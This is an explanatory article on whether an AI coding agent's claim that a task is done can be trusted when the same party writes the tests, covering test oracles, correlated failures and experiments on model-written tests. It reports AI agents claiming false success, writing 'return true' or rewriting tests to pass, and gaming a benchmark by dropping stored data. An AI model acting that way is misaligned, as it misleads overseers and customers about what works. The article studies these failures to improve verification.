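# Can an AI agent's claim that a task is done be trusted when the same party writes the tests?

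## Who does the work, who writes the tests and who decides

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as edit files and run commands. In software development, an agent can read a company's code, change it, write tests for the change, run them and report that the task is complete. A test is a short program that runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. When all the tests pass, the change often goes into production, where customers start to use it.

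Some teams now leave nearly all of this to agents. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal OpenAI product of about a million lines, all written by the company's Codex agent, including the tests. Willison (2026) wrote about another such team in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* and asked how anyone can prove that software works when agents write both the software and its tests. He thought it was perhaps the most consequential question in software development at the time.

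### From a task to a release

In an invented example, an engineer at a billing software company asks an agent to build a monthly invoice export, a file that lists every invoice a customer issued in a given month. That request is the task. The engineer attaches acceptance criteria, the conditions the work must meet before anyone accepts it. The file must open in a spreadsheet, the total must match the sum of the invoices, and each invoice must appear in the file for its month. *AI Coding Agents*, an explainer from the conference organiser AI Engineer, distinguishes such criteria from the "definition of done", which adds requirements beyond how the software behaves, such as a review.

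The agent now attempts the task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, calls each attempt a "trial" and recommends several trials per task when measuring an agent, because a model's output varies from run to run. During the attempt, the agent searches the code, edits files, runs commands and edits again. It also writes self-written tests, meaning tests written by the same agent or model whose work they check. One test places an invoice a minute before the end of January and checks that it appears in the January file. Another places an invoice a minute after the end of January and checks that it appears in the February file. Both pass, and the agent posts its completion claim, a message that the export is finished and all tests are green.

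The agent's human colleagues then receive the change as a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the shared code. The company's servers run the tests again, which programmers call continuous integration, and a reviewer reads the change. These two steps form the promotion gate, which a piece of work (or an agent itself) must pass before it goes into production. AI Engineer separates five easily confused states: applied, when the files have changed; checked, when someone has the specified observations; accepted, when the responsible reviewer has approved; integrated, when the shared version includes the change; and released. When the agent claims the task is done, the invoice export has reached the second state, checked.

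It is also wrong, because the agent took "month" to mean a month in UTC, but the customer, a firm in Berlin, keeps its accounts in local time. Berlin is an hour ahead of UTC in winter. An invoice issued there at 00:30 on 1 February is dated 23:30 on 31 January in UTC, so the export puts it in the January file, while the firm records it in February. The same happens to every invoice issued in the first hour of a winter month or the first two hours of a summer one. No test fails, because the agent also used UTC when it wrote the test for "a minute before the end of January". A reviewer who skims the tests might even be impressed that the agent checked the boundary.

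The fault lies in the test oracle, the part of a test that fixes what the correct result is. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, give the idea a formal shape. Let *a* stand for a run of the software, input and observed response together. An oracle *D* takes *a* and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some runs. *G*, the ground truth, is an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, and which nobody possesses outside the most trivial cases. Then:

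- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: every run it accepts is correct.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: it accepts every correct run.

The agent's oracle is unsound for the Berlin firm because it accepts a January file that contains a February invoice. It is also incomplete, because it would reject an export repaired to follow Berlin time. Tests that professionals write with care can also reject correct work. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy while solving a flight-booking problem from a public benchmark. The solution served the user better than the expected answer, but it failed the evaluation as written.

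A shared error is a mistake that the worker and the checker both make for the same reason, such as the UTC month. AI Engineer describes a similar error, in which an agent assumes that a service will always supply a marker for the next page of results and builds both the program and its tests on that assumption. More tests of the same kind do not help, because a hundred more invoices with UTC dates would all pass too.

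Barr and colleagues write that when no formal specification or automated oracle can supply the right answer, the final source is a human being, who may know of expectations and norms that nobody wrote down. Here, the acceptance criteria mentioned only "its month", but the firm's accountant knows without looking it up that the books use the office's local time.

### Claims and outcomes

A completion claim is an agent's statement that a task is done, which is separate from the actual result. Anthropic reserves the word "outcome" for the final state of the environment. When an agent tells a traveller that a flight is booked, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. False success is a completion claim that the actual end state contradicts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that confirms a changed reservation and a $686 refund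 when the database has no record of either. Agents that fail at a task often claim success, though how often depends heavily on the setting. Such a claim harms customers without alerting them, whereas after a crash or a refusal they at least know to try again. Advani uses "honest failure" for cases where the agent says that it could not do the task or hands the customer to a person.

The invoice agent's claim counts as false success, although the agent ran every test it mentioned and reported the results accurately. An overclaim, by contrast, is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, whether or not the task succeeded. If the agent had written that it compared the export with last year's accounts, but its command log contained no such comparison, that would be an overclaim even if the export were perfect. A reader can catch an overclaim by checking the log, but would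 not catch the UTC mistake that way because its log looks entirely in order.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what people wanted the measure to capture. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how agents at StrongDM, which makes access-management software, began writing `return true`, a line that passes a narrow test and does nothing else. The invoice agent tried to build the right thing but misread the request, so its failure was not reward hacking. The distinction matters because a remedy for cheating may do little to prevent misunderstanding.

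### A test as an aid and a test as evidence

Self-written tests can still be useful. Marick (2003), a software-testing consultant, distinguished tests that support programming from tests that critique the product. Programmers run the first kind after a change to reassure themselves that they changed what they intended and nothing else. People use the second kind to look for faults in a finished product.

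Advice on coding agents relies heavily on the first use. Anthropic tells users of Claude Code, its coding agent, to give the agent a check it can run, because otherwise it stops when the work looks done and the user has to notice every mistake. With a check, the agent can work, read the result and try again until the check passes. In *Agentic manual testing*, Willison recommends having agents write tests first to make sure they have run their own code. He adds that code can pass its tests and still crash a server on startup or leave out a crucial part of the screen.

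The second use begins when someone else relies on the tests passing. The invoice tests probably helped the agent, which might otherwise have dropped the last invoice of each month or counted one twice. But if the same tests are offered to the Berlin accountant as a reason to trust the export, they don't cover the question she would ask. The value of the same tests therefore depends on who relies on them and what that person needs to know.

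Some tools try to record an agent's own checks so that a reader can inspect them. Willison's Showboat, for example, has a command that runs another command and records its real output in a document, which makes it harder for the agent to overstate its results. For the invoice export, a Showboat document would accurately show the UTC tests passing, but it wouldn't show whether those tests were adequate.

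A more demanding approach is to use held-out tests, which the agent cannot see while it works. These could be a list of thirty real invoices, with the month in which the accountant booked each, stored on a server the agent cannot read. For evaluating coding agents, AI Engineer recommends visible tests for feedback during the work and held-out tests for judging what the agent delivers.

### Four roles

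Completing and testing a task involves four jobs, which different parties can hold: doing the work, writing the acceptance criteria and tests, running the tests, and deciding whether the work goes forward. Running the tests includes choosing the code version and environment, and noticing whether each test ran at all. AI Engineer points out that GitHub, a widely used site for storing and reviewing code, can count a skipped check as acceptable.

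GitHub's settings for its own agent, Copilot, can change who does these jobs. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository (a project's store of code) requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change cannot supply one of them, and another reviewer must approve. By default, the automated test runs also wait until a person has looked at the change and pressed a button. This is a security measure, because those runs may have access to passwords and other secrets, but it also gives a person part of the third role. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced in March that administrators could remove this step. The fourth role changed in September, when GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could count an approval from Copilot's reviewing tool towards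 the required number. The option is off by default, administrators can limit it to certain files, and new changes cancel the approval. The announcement does not specify whether the option extends to pull requests that Copilot itself wrote.

The OpenAI team went further. Lopopolo writes that people on the team set priorities, turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check the outcomes. The agent writes the code and the tests, reviews its own changes, asks other agents for reviews, and often merges the result itself. People may review a pull request but do not have to. Lopopolo defends this as a trade-off for a team whose agents produce far more than people can read, because corrections take little effort while waiting causes long delays. He warns against assuming that the approach will carry over to projects without similar investment.

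StrongDM's rules forbid human code review. McCarthy explains that ordinary tests were inadequate because an agent could rewrite a test to match the code, or write code that passed the test trivially. The team turned to "scenarios", which describe what a user wants to accomplish from start to finish, and often stores them outside the codebase. An LLM judge, a language model that grades the output or conduct of an AI system, then helps to estimate how often the software would satisfy the user. Willison compares the scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) warns that a judge of the same class of technology as the builder may have the same blind spots. Both points seem fair, and they concern different roles. StrongDM has moved the criteria away from the worker but given much of the judging to a machine of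 the same general kind.

| Arrangement | Does the work | Writes criteria and tests | Runs the tests | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, default settings | Agent | The project's people, plus any tests the agent adds | GitHub's servers, after a person presses the button | A reviewer other than the requester, where the project requires approval |
| Copilot, both options on | Agent | As above | GitHub's servers, automatically | Copilot's reviewing tool can supply an approval |
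| Lopopolo's team at OpenAI | Agent | People set criteria; the agent writes tests | Agent | Mostly agents; people validate outcomes |
| McCarthy's team at StrongDM | Agents | People curate scenarios | Automated system | Scores, partly from an LLM judge; people watch them |
| Developer releasing its own agent | The agent, on trial tasks | The developer's staff | The developer's test system | The developer |

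Self-certification means that the party being judged also declares that it has passed. An agent certifies itself when it writes a change, writes and runs the tests, and merges the change based on the result. Independent verification is checking by a party that did not do the work and does not answer to those who did. A colleague who reviews a Copilot pull request meets the first condition but fails the second if the requester is her manager.

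Many arrangements fall in between. Anthropic's course material distinguishes the agent's running feedback loop from a final check by a "verifier subagent", a separate instance that starts without the conversation that produced the code, so that assumptions made there do not affect its verdict. This makes the checker partly independent of the worker, but if the task description still specifies only "monthly", a fresh instance of the same model could easily choose UTC again.

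### Two meanings of "the same party"

"The same party" can mean a single agent or model that both does the work and writes the tests for it. The invoice export is an example, and the tests check one piece of software.

In the other case, the company or team that built an agent writes the tests it must pass before release. These tests assess the agent itself, which need not have written any of them. Suppose the billing company wants to sell its invoice agent to others. Its staff assemble two hundred invoicing tasks with graders, the logic that scores each attempt, and agree to launch if the agent passes 95 per cent of them. If the staff also think of months in UTC, they will write the old mistake into the tests. They also face a new pressure, because they choose the tasks and the pass mark and want the product to ship.

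Developers still have good reasons to write such tests. Anthropic argues that writing them forces a product team to define success, and notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how to handle an edge case. The meaning of "month" is one such edge case. Anthropic cites Descript, a maker of video-editing software, whose product team defined the criteria for its own editing agent, used language models as graders and had people check the grading periodically.

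The first meaning applies in the sections on shared mistakes, experiments with self-written checks, completion claims in benchmarks, hidden tests and expert review, and records of real coding sessions and failures. The second applies in the sections on how organisations check agents before production and on developers who write their own release tests. The reasoning about shared mistakes applies to both meanings, as do the methods for separating acceptance criteria from the system they are used to judge.

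## What a passed test proves when worker and tester share mistakes

The invoice export for the Berlin firm passed every test but was wrong. A pass is still evidence that the work is correct, and we can calculate its strength with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Let *p* be the chance that the work is correct before anyone tests it. Let *a* be the chance that correct work passes, and *m*, the miss rate, the chance that wrong work passes. Work can be correct and pass, with probability *pa*, or it can be wrong and pass anyway, with probability (1 − *p*)*m*. The share of passes that come from correct work is therefore:

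P(correct | pass) = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 tasks right and correct work passes the tests 95% of the time, so 57 correct results pass. If the tests miss a fifth of the 40 wrong results, 8 of those pass too, and 57 of the 65 passes, about 88%, are correct. Now suppose the tester shares the worker's errors and the tests miss 70% of the wrong results. Then 28 wrong results pass and only 57 of the 85 passes are correct, so a pass raises the chance that a result is correct only from 60% to about 67%.

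| Miss rate *m* | Wrong results that pass | All passes | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 59 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 8 | 65 | 88% |
| 0.7 | 28 | 85 | 67% |
| 0.95 | 38 | 95 | 60% |

A pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by *a*/*m*, which is 4.75 for the tests that miss a fifth of wrong work and about 1.4 for the tests that miss 70%. When *m* is 0.95, wrong work passes as often as correct work, so a pass is no evidence that the work is correct. More tasks pass when the tests miss more mistakes, so a manager who watches only the pass rate will prefer the tester who shares the agent's mistakes and passes 85 tasks instead of 65.

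The difficulty of the work matters as much as the quality of the tests. If the team keeps the tests that miss a fifth of wrong work but gives the agent harder jobs, and the agent gets only 30% of them right, the share of passes that are correct also falls to 67%.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

One remedy is to add a second checker. If each checker misses 20% of wrong results, both will usually miss more than 4% of them, because a checker is usually more likely to miss an error that the other has missed. The figure would be 4% (20% of 20%) only if their misses were independent.

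Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. They studied N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished versions vote on each answer. For every input *x*, they define θ(*x*) as the proportion of all programmers whose version would fail on it. If one picks two versions at random, the chance that a given one fails on a random input is the mean of θ, and the chance that both fail is the mean of θ². If failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be the square of the mean of θ. The mean of θ² exceeds that by the variance of θ, so joint failure is more common than independence predicts whenever some inputs are harder than others. Independence requires every input to be equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee considered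 unlikely in most applications.

Two coins illustrate the point. Each lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the tosses were independent. The difference arises because the coins share a condition, even though neither affects the other.

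*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends Eckhardt and Lee's result about programs and inputs to checkers and faults. If a checking procedure has its own miss rate for each fault, the probability that two separate applications of it both miss a random fault is the mean of the squared miss rates. Suppose all checkers always miss the same 10% of faults and miss each of the other 90% one time in nine. Each checker then misses 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 20% of faults. Two checkers both miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/81, or about 11%, because a fault that the first one misses is more likely to be one of the hard ones. That is nearly three times the 4% expected if their misses were independent. A third checker lowers the figure to 10.1%, and adding more can't bring it below 10%.

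The second checker is still worth having. In the example with 60 correct tasks in 100, if correct work passes both checkers 90% of the time, about 92% of the tasks that pass both are correct. Multiplying the checkers' error rates, which assumes their mistakes are independent, would give 97%.

This calculation may even be too optimistic, because it assumes that the two checkers look for any particular fault independently of each other. A reviewing agent that reads the first agent's explanation before looking at the code doesn't meet that condition.

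Shared mistakes also weaken voting. Under a failure pattern that Eckhardt and Lee thought plausible but had not measured, a system needed seventeen versions to reach the reliability that five would provide if they failed independently. On any input that more than half of programmers would get wrong, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 60% of a model's instances would misread "month" as a UTC month, a panel of three would probably choose UTC, and a panel of a hundred almost certainly would.

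### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on how often real programmers' programs fail on the same inputs. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote the same program from a single specification. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read simulated radar echoes, checked fifteen conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor.

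Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project and answered their questions by e-mail to avoid giving accidental hints in conversation. Each student received fifteen sets of inputs with the expected outputs for debugging. Each finished program then had to pass 200 random test cases. These were different for every program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them and biased the comparison.

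Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a 28th version, the "gold program". Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of about 100, above the 2.33 required.

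Programs from the two universities failed on some of the same inputs, even though the universities are on opposite sides of the country. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically valid but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by considering only one of the two possible angles, zero and 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, whose ambiguities had been removed during earlier use. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

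Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized Knight and Leveson's experiment. They called the programming process casual, the problem small and the 200-case acceptance test inadequate. They also pointed to their own study, which had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They added that the UCLA researchers had published no test of independence for their study. They also cited *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led experiment with twenty programs in which one of the critics, John Kelly, had taken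 part. It used a method close to UCLA's and, by Knight and Leveson's account, reached the same conclusion as theirs.

That is one side's account of the dispute, but Knight and Leveson seem right to count coincident failures, because a voting system compares outputs. They limited their conclusion to one application, and the programs ran to about a thousand lines at most. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

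Redundancy did help in the Virginia and Irvine data. The average failure rate was 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs voting, about seventeen times lower. The gain would have been larger if the programs had failed independently.

In their reply, Knight and Leveson also write that if programmers are likely to make certain common errors, the people who construct the test data are likely to make them too. They cite a study of eight program versions by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Shared errors are therefore a problem for human testers too, not only when an agent writes both the code and the test.

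### Checkers that find different things hard

If worker and tester share mistakes because they find the same things difficult, a tester that finds different things difficult should catch more of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that deliberately use different methods. They showed that using different methods lowers the chance of several versions of a program failing at once, and that in theory such versions can fail together even less often than independent ones.

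According to Littlewood and colleagues, the chance that checking procedures A and B both miss a random fault is the average, across faults, of the product of their miss rates for each fault. This is lower than the product of their average miss rates when the two rates have negative covariance, which happens when A tends to miss the faults that B tends to catch.

Suppose half of the faults in some invoicing software are coding slips and half are misread requirements. The agent's tests miss 10% of the slips and 50% of the misreadings. An accountant who compares a sample of exported invoices with her books misses 50% of the slips and 10% of the misreadings. Each misses 30% of the faults overall. If a fresh copy of the agent writes a second set of tests, the two sets together miss 13% of the faults, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. The agent's tests and the accountant together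 miss 5%, although the accountant alone misses as many faults as the second set of tests would.

Littlewood and colleagues admit that separately written programs may be unlikely to fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. They think real gains are more plausible in fault-finding, where people already choose methods such as inspection and testing because each catches different faults.

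According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have cut the cost of writing programs so much that people have begun to experiment with many versions of one specification. Many copies of one model working from one specification are closer to Eckhardt and Lee's single population than to Littlewood and Miller's different methods. Whether different models differ enough to help is an empirical question, discussed in the section on separating acceptance criteria.

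### Trying again until the tests pass

A coding agent usually keeps trying after a failed test. Anthropic's advice to let the agent work against a check until it passes is sensible if the agent can do the task. Otherwise, every attempt is wrong, and each new one is another chance for faulty work to pass the tests.

Suppose the tests pass a wrong attempt with probability *m* = 0.2, and attempts are independent. The chance that the tests reject ten wrong attempts in a row is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the agent gets a false pass about 89% of the time. After three wrong attempts, the chance of a false pass is already nearly half. Even with excellent tests, where *m* = 0.01, it is almost 10% over ten wrong attempts.

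Retries also lower the share of passes that are correct. Suppose again that there are 100 tasks, and that the agent does 60 correctly at every attempt and can never do the other 40. With up to ten attempts each, nearly all of the 60 pass, but so do about 36 of the 40. Only 63% of the passes are then correct, down from 88% with a single attempt.

Real attempts are not independent. An agent that keeps submitting the same wrong program to the same fixed tests will usually keep getting the same rejection, so 89% is too high for that agent. It may be too low for an agent that learns from each rejection. The UC Berkeley paper *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that every error message and benchmark score reveals more about what the evaluator rewards. Later attempts may then fit the tests better than they serve the program's purpose. The paper recommends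 a final evaluation on inputs that developers withheld throughout the work.

The number of attempts is therefore part of the evidence. A pull request that shows only the final, passing run looks the same whether the agent passed on the first attempt or the tenth.

### Where the right answer comes from

The value of *m* depends largely on where the tests get their correct answers. The difficulty of obtaining those answers is called the test oracle problem. Running a program a million times is easy, but someone or something must also determine the correct output for each run.

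Knight and Leveson faced this problem themselves. Each input required 241 correct values, which nobody could check by hand for a million inputs, so they relied on the gold program. It had already run on several million test cases, and a group at Virginia had gone through it step by step. They acknowledged that all 28 programs might still share an undetected fault. Such a fault could only have strengthened their experiment's conclusion, but it would have reached production if the same tests had been used to decide whether to release the software.

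Some advocates of writing two versions of safety-critical programs proposed running both on many inputs and treating agreement as proof of correctness. Knight and Leveson note that two earlier experiments had done this, and so could have missed errors common to both programs.

Self-written tests have the same weakness on a smaller scale, as the UTC month showed. If the agent copies the expected value from the program's own output, the test will always pass on that version, and *m* is 1. The test can still be useful later, since it will fail if somebody accidentally changes the behaviour.

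### Two gaps that testing cannot close

Sometimes the tests lack the right answer because nobody wrote it down. Krentsel and colleagues describe software development as a loop in which an agent revises a program until an evaluator, such as a test suite, accepts it. The evaluator checks the program against written requirements under a "model", a set of assumptions about the conditions in which the program will run. The requirement gap is their term for the difference between what people want and what they write down, and the model gap is the difference between the assumed conditions and those in production.

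The main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent had to make one faster. Its version had about six times the throughput and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark produced its values from a predictable sequence, so the new program kept only the seed, the number that starts the sequence, and recalculated each value when the benchmark requested it.

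The requirement gap was a missing rule that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. Krentsel and colleagues admit that this had not occurred to them either, because it seemed too obvious to write down. The model gap was that the benchmark used predictable values, while real users save values nobody can predict. More realistic test data would have exposed this trick without supplying the missing rule, and adding the rule would not have made the benchmark less predictable.

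A third gap, the evaluation gap, lies inside the loop. It exists when the evaluator accepts a program that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions, usually because nobody tested the relevant case. The Berlin export could have failed through any of the three:

- The acceptance criteria specify "its month" without naming a time zone. This is the requirement gap, and it is what happened.
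- The criteria specify Berlin time, but the team assumes that customers issue invoices only during office hours. No test covers the hour after midnight, and the model gap hides the error.
- The team knows about invoices issued at night and forgets to test one. This is the evaluation gap.

More thorough testing helps with the forgotten case. In principle, a formal proof can close the evaluation gap completely by showing that the program meets its stated requirements in every situation the model allows, but it cannot show that those are the right requirements or situations. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) describes a case from mathematics. Researchers compared an OpenAI proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, with a version verified by the proof-checking system Lean. They did not find the original proof wrong, but in one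 place the Lean version needed a stronger assumption, so Lean had verified a weaker result than the original claimed.

Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that the requirement and model gaps are closed. They make an exception for tightly bounded problems, such as a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, where one can state the required result for every input. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) takes a similar view of software that agents produce, leaving the requirement gap to human approval and the model gap to evidence from the running system.

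In Bayes' rule, "correct" has to mean acceptable to the customer in production, because that is what the customer wants to know. Suppose a team estimates *m* by planting coding slips in finished programs and counting how many its tests catch. This sample leaves out misread requirements and false assumptions about production, so the estimate of *m* will probably be too low and the team's confidence too high.

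Extra reviewers have the same limitation when they work from the same documents. Krentsel and colleagues note that such reviewers may examine the program more thoroughly without producing new evidence that the requirements match what people want. In Littlewood and colleagues' terms, the UTC month is a fault that nearly every such reviewer misses, and averaging over many reviewers does not make it easier to find.

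### Honest mistakes and easy tests

A mistake that the worker and tester share in good faith raises *m*. An incentive for the tester to write an easy test also raises *m*, as when a developer needs a pass to launch or when training rewards an agent for passing.

An incentive can have this effect without any intention to deceive. Krentsel and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns a reward for the dust it collects, so it empties its dirt onto the floor and sweeps it up again. An agent that tries many programs and keeps the highest-scoring one can arrive at a trick in much the same way. It is therefore more useful to ask what each explanation predicts than whether the agent meant to cheat.

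If false passes come from honest mistakes that worker and tester share, they should cluster where the request is ambiguous or the problem is hard. They should be about as common when nothing depends on the result as when something does. A fresh copy of the same model, with no stake in the outcome, should often make the same mistakes. A mistaken test should also reject correct work, as the UTC test would, so *a* falls while *m* rises. Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that invents a business rule, such as silently dropping duplicate refund requests, without being rewarded for it. Tests the agent wrote from the same rule would miss the error, though independent tests might catch it.

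If the tester instead has an incentive to write easy tests, *m* should rise with the reward for passing, and tests should become weaker after the code has failed them. An easy test accepts almost everything, so *a* stays high. A tester with the same knowledge but nothing to gain should write harder tests and find more faults.

Changing the tester can therefore fix one problem and leave the other. A fresh copy of the model with no reward for passing the code may still choose UTC. The vendor's own accountant will probably get the month right but may be reluctant to delay the launch.

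A single false pass is often consistent with both a gap in the tester's knowledge and a reward for exploiting the tests. In the key-value store example, people left out a requirement in good faith, and a search that optimized for speed exploited the omission. Experiments can separate the two causes by changing what the tester knows while holding the reward fixed, or the reverse.

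## Experiments on tests and checks that agents write for their own work

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) asked language models to write tests for faulty programs and varied what each model could see while writing them. The set-up didn't reward models for letting a program pass, so the differences the researchers found probably come from what the models could see rather than from incentives.

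### Tests written with and without sight of the code

The models themselves wrote the faulty programs. Konstantinou and colleagues used three public collections of Python exercises: HumanEval+ with 164 exercises, MBPP with 974 introductory ones, and BigCodeBench with 1,140 harder ones that draw on 139 libraries. Each exercise has a description, a correct reference program and a set of tests. Five models wrote ten programs per exercise from the description alone: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini.

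Konstantinou and colleagues kept only programs that ran without crashing but gave a wrong answer on at least one reference test. They then dropped any program that failed more than half of the reference tests, since almost any test would expose it. For each exercise, they kept the program that failed the fewest. The final programs therefore run, look plausible and give wrong answers in a minority of cases, much like the invoice export.

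Konstantinou and colleagues mainly compared two ways of asking a model for tests. The first imitated an ordinary coding session: the model received the description, replied with the faulty program, and was then asked for tests. The researchers inserted the stored program as the reply so that every method faced the same faults. In the second, the same model started a new conversation and saw only the description. A fault counted as detected if some test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference program, because a failure that also occurs on the correct program is not evidence of a fault.

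The models' tests detected about 14% of the faults when they were written after the faulty code, and about 25% when they were written from the description alone.

This comparison changes two things at once, because in the coding session the model can see the code and also appears to have written it. To help separate them, a further condition gave the model both the description and the faulty code in a new conversation, with no sign of who wrote the program. The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each model lost compared with working from the description alone.

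| Model | Sees the code in a new conversation | Sees the code as its own earlier reply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |

The columns are close, so seeing the code seems to cause nearly all of the drop in detection, and having written it adds little or nothing. The verifier subagent in Anthropic's course material may therefore lose most of the benefit of starting without the earlier conversation if it reads the code before it decides what the code should do. When the models already had the code, adding the description raised detection by only 1.9 points on average.

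Prompting the models to reason more did not help either. Konstantinou and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step about the expected behaviour before writing tests. They also had models summarise the code first, or draft tests and then question them. When the models could see the code, tests from all three methods detected roughly 13 to 16 points fewer faults than tests from a plain request with only the description. This was no better than a plain request that included the code. With the self-questioning method, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374, but the larger set caught fewer faults.

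The usual measures of test quality would not have revealed any of this. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, averaged between 95% and 99% for every model that had the description, whether or not it also saw the code. Tests written from the description alone often *triggered* fewer faults, meaning they less often ran the program on an input where it misbehaved, yet they detected more. Konstantinou and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that these tests more often had the right expected answer, though they did not grade the expected answers directly. That explanation puts the problem in the oracle, as at the Berlin firm.

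*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) examines test suites from eleven models. It finds that coverage and mutation scores (the share of deliberately planted faults that tests catch) can be informative when developers can assume the code is correct and want tests to catch later mistakes. A reviewer deciding whether to accept an agent's new code cannot assume it is correct. The quality of model-written tests also fell substantially after code changes in *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026), although the tests covered 79% of lines on the unmodified programs.

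Even 25% is low. It corresponds to a miss rate of 0.75, against 0.86 for tests written after the code, and at either rate a pass is weak evidence that the work is correct. Both figures probably overstate the miss rate in everyday work, because Konstantinou and colleagues chose faults that are hard to expose. Their models also could not run the tests against the program and think about the failures, since the procedure only repaired tests that would not compile. And the exercises are small, whereas a real project has existing tests and behaviour to compare with.

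Konstantinou and colleagues repeated the experiment on MBPP with three kinds of weakened description. Tests written from these descriptions alone still detected 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written from the original description and the code. This is encouraging, but it probably does not carry over to the invoice export, because a model can often guess the intended behavior in a vague textbook exercise but has no way of guessing how a firm in Berlin does its accounting.

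### When the repair and its test are both wrong

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured shared errors on real bugs. The bugs came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in open-source Python projects, each with the developers' repair and tests. For each of 433 bugs, an agent running GPT-5-mini had to write a repair and a reproduction test, which should fail while the bug exists and pass once it is fixed. Tan and colleagues judged the agent's repair with the developers' tests, and the agent's test by whether it failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' repair.

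The repair was wrong for about 38% of the bugs and the test for about 28%. Both were wrong for 19.9% of the bugs, 1.87 times the 10.6% expected if the two had failed independently. When the test was wrong, the repair was also wrong in 72% of cases.

Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that the repair and the test are based on the same misreading of what the software should do. That is plausible, but Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts an excess of joint failures whenever some problems are harder than others, even without any misreading. We can't tell from the 1.87 how much of the excess comes from each cause. Anyone deciding whether to accept the repair faces the same risk either way.

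Shared misreadings also account for at most about half of the wrong repairs. Of the 166 bugs that the agent failed to repair, 80 had tests that met the usual standard, failing on the buggy code and passing on the developers' repair. These tests also passed on the agent's wrong repairs, and the agent stopped when it saw them pass.

A bug in SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, shows how this can happen. SymPy left out the brackets around some denominators when it printed a formula, which changed the formula's meaning. Tan and colleagues compare three tests for it:

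- A rigorous test states the exact output that SymPy should print. It accepts the developers' repair and rejects a wrong one that merely simplifies the troublesome formula away before printing.
- A lax test checks only that the output differs from the known bad output. It accepts both repairs.
- A misaligned test demands the simplified formula. It accepts the wrong repair and rejects the right one.

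The misaligned test contains a shared error, but the lax test doesn't rest on a false belief. A different model that understood SymPy better might still write the lax test, because a test that detects the reported symptom looks finished.

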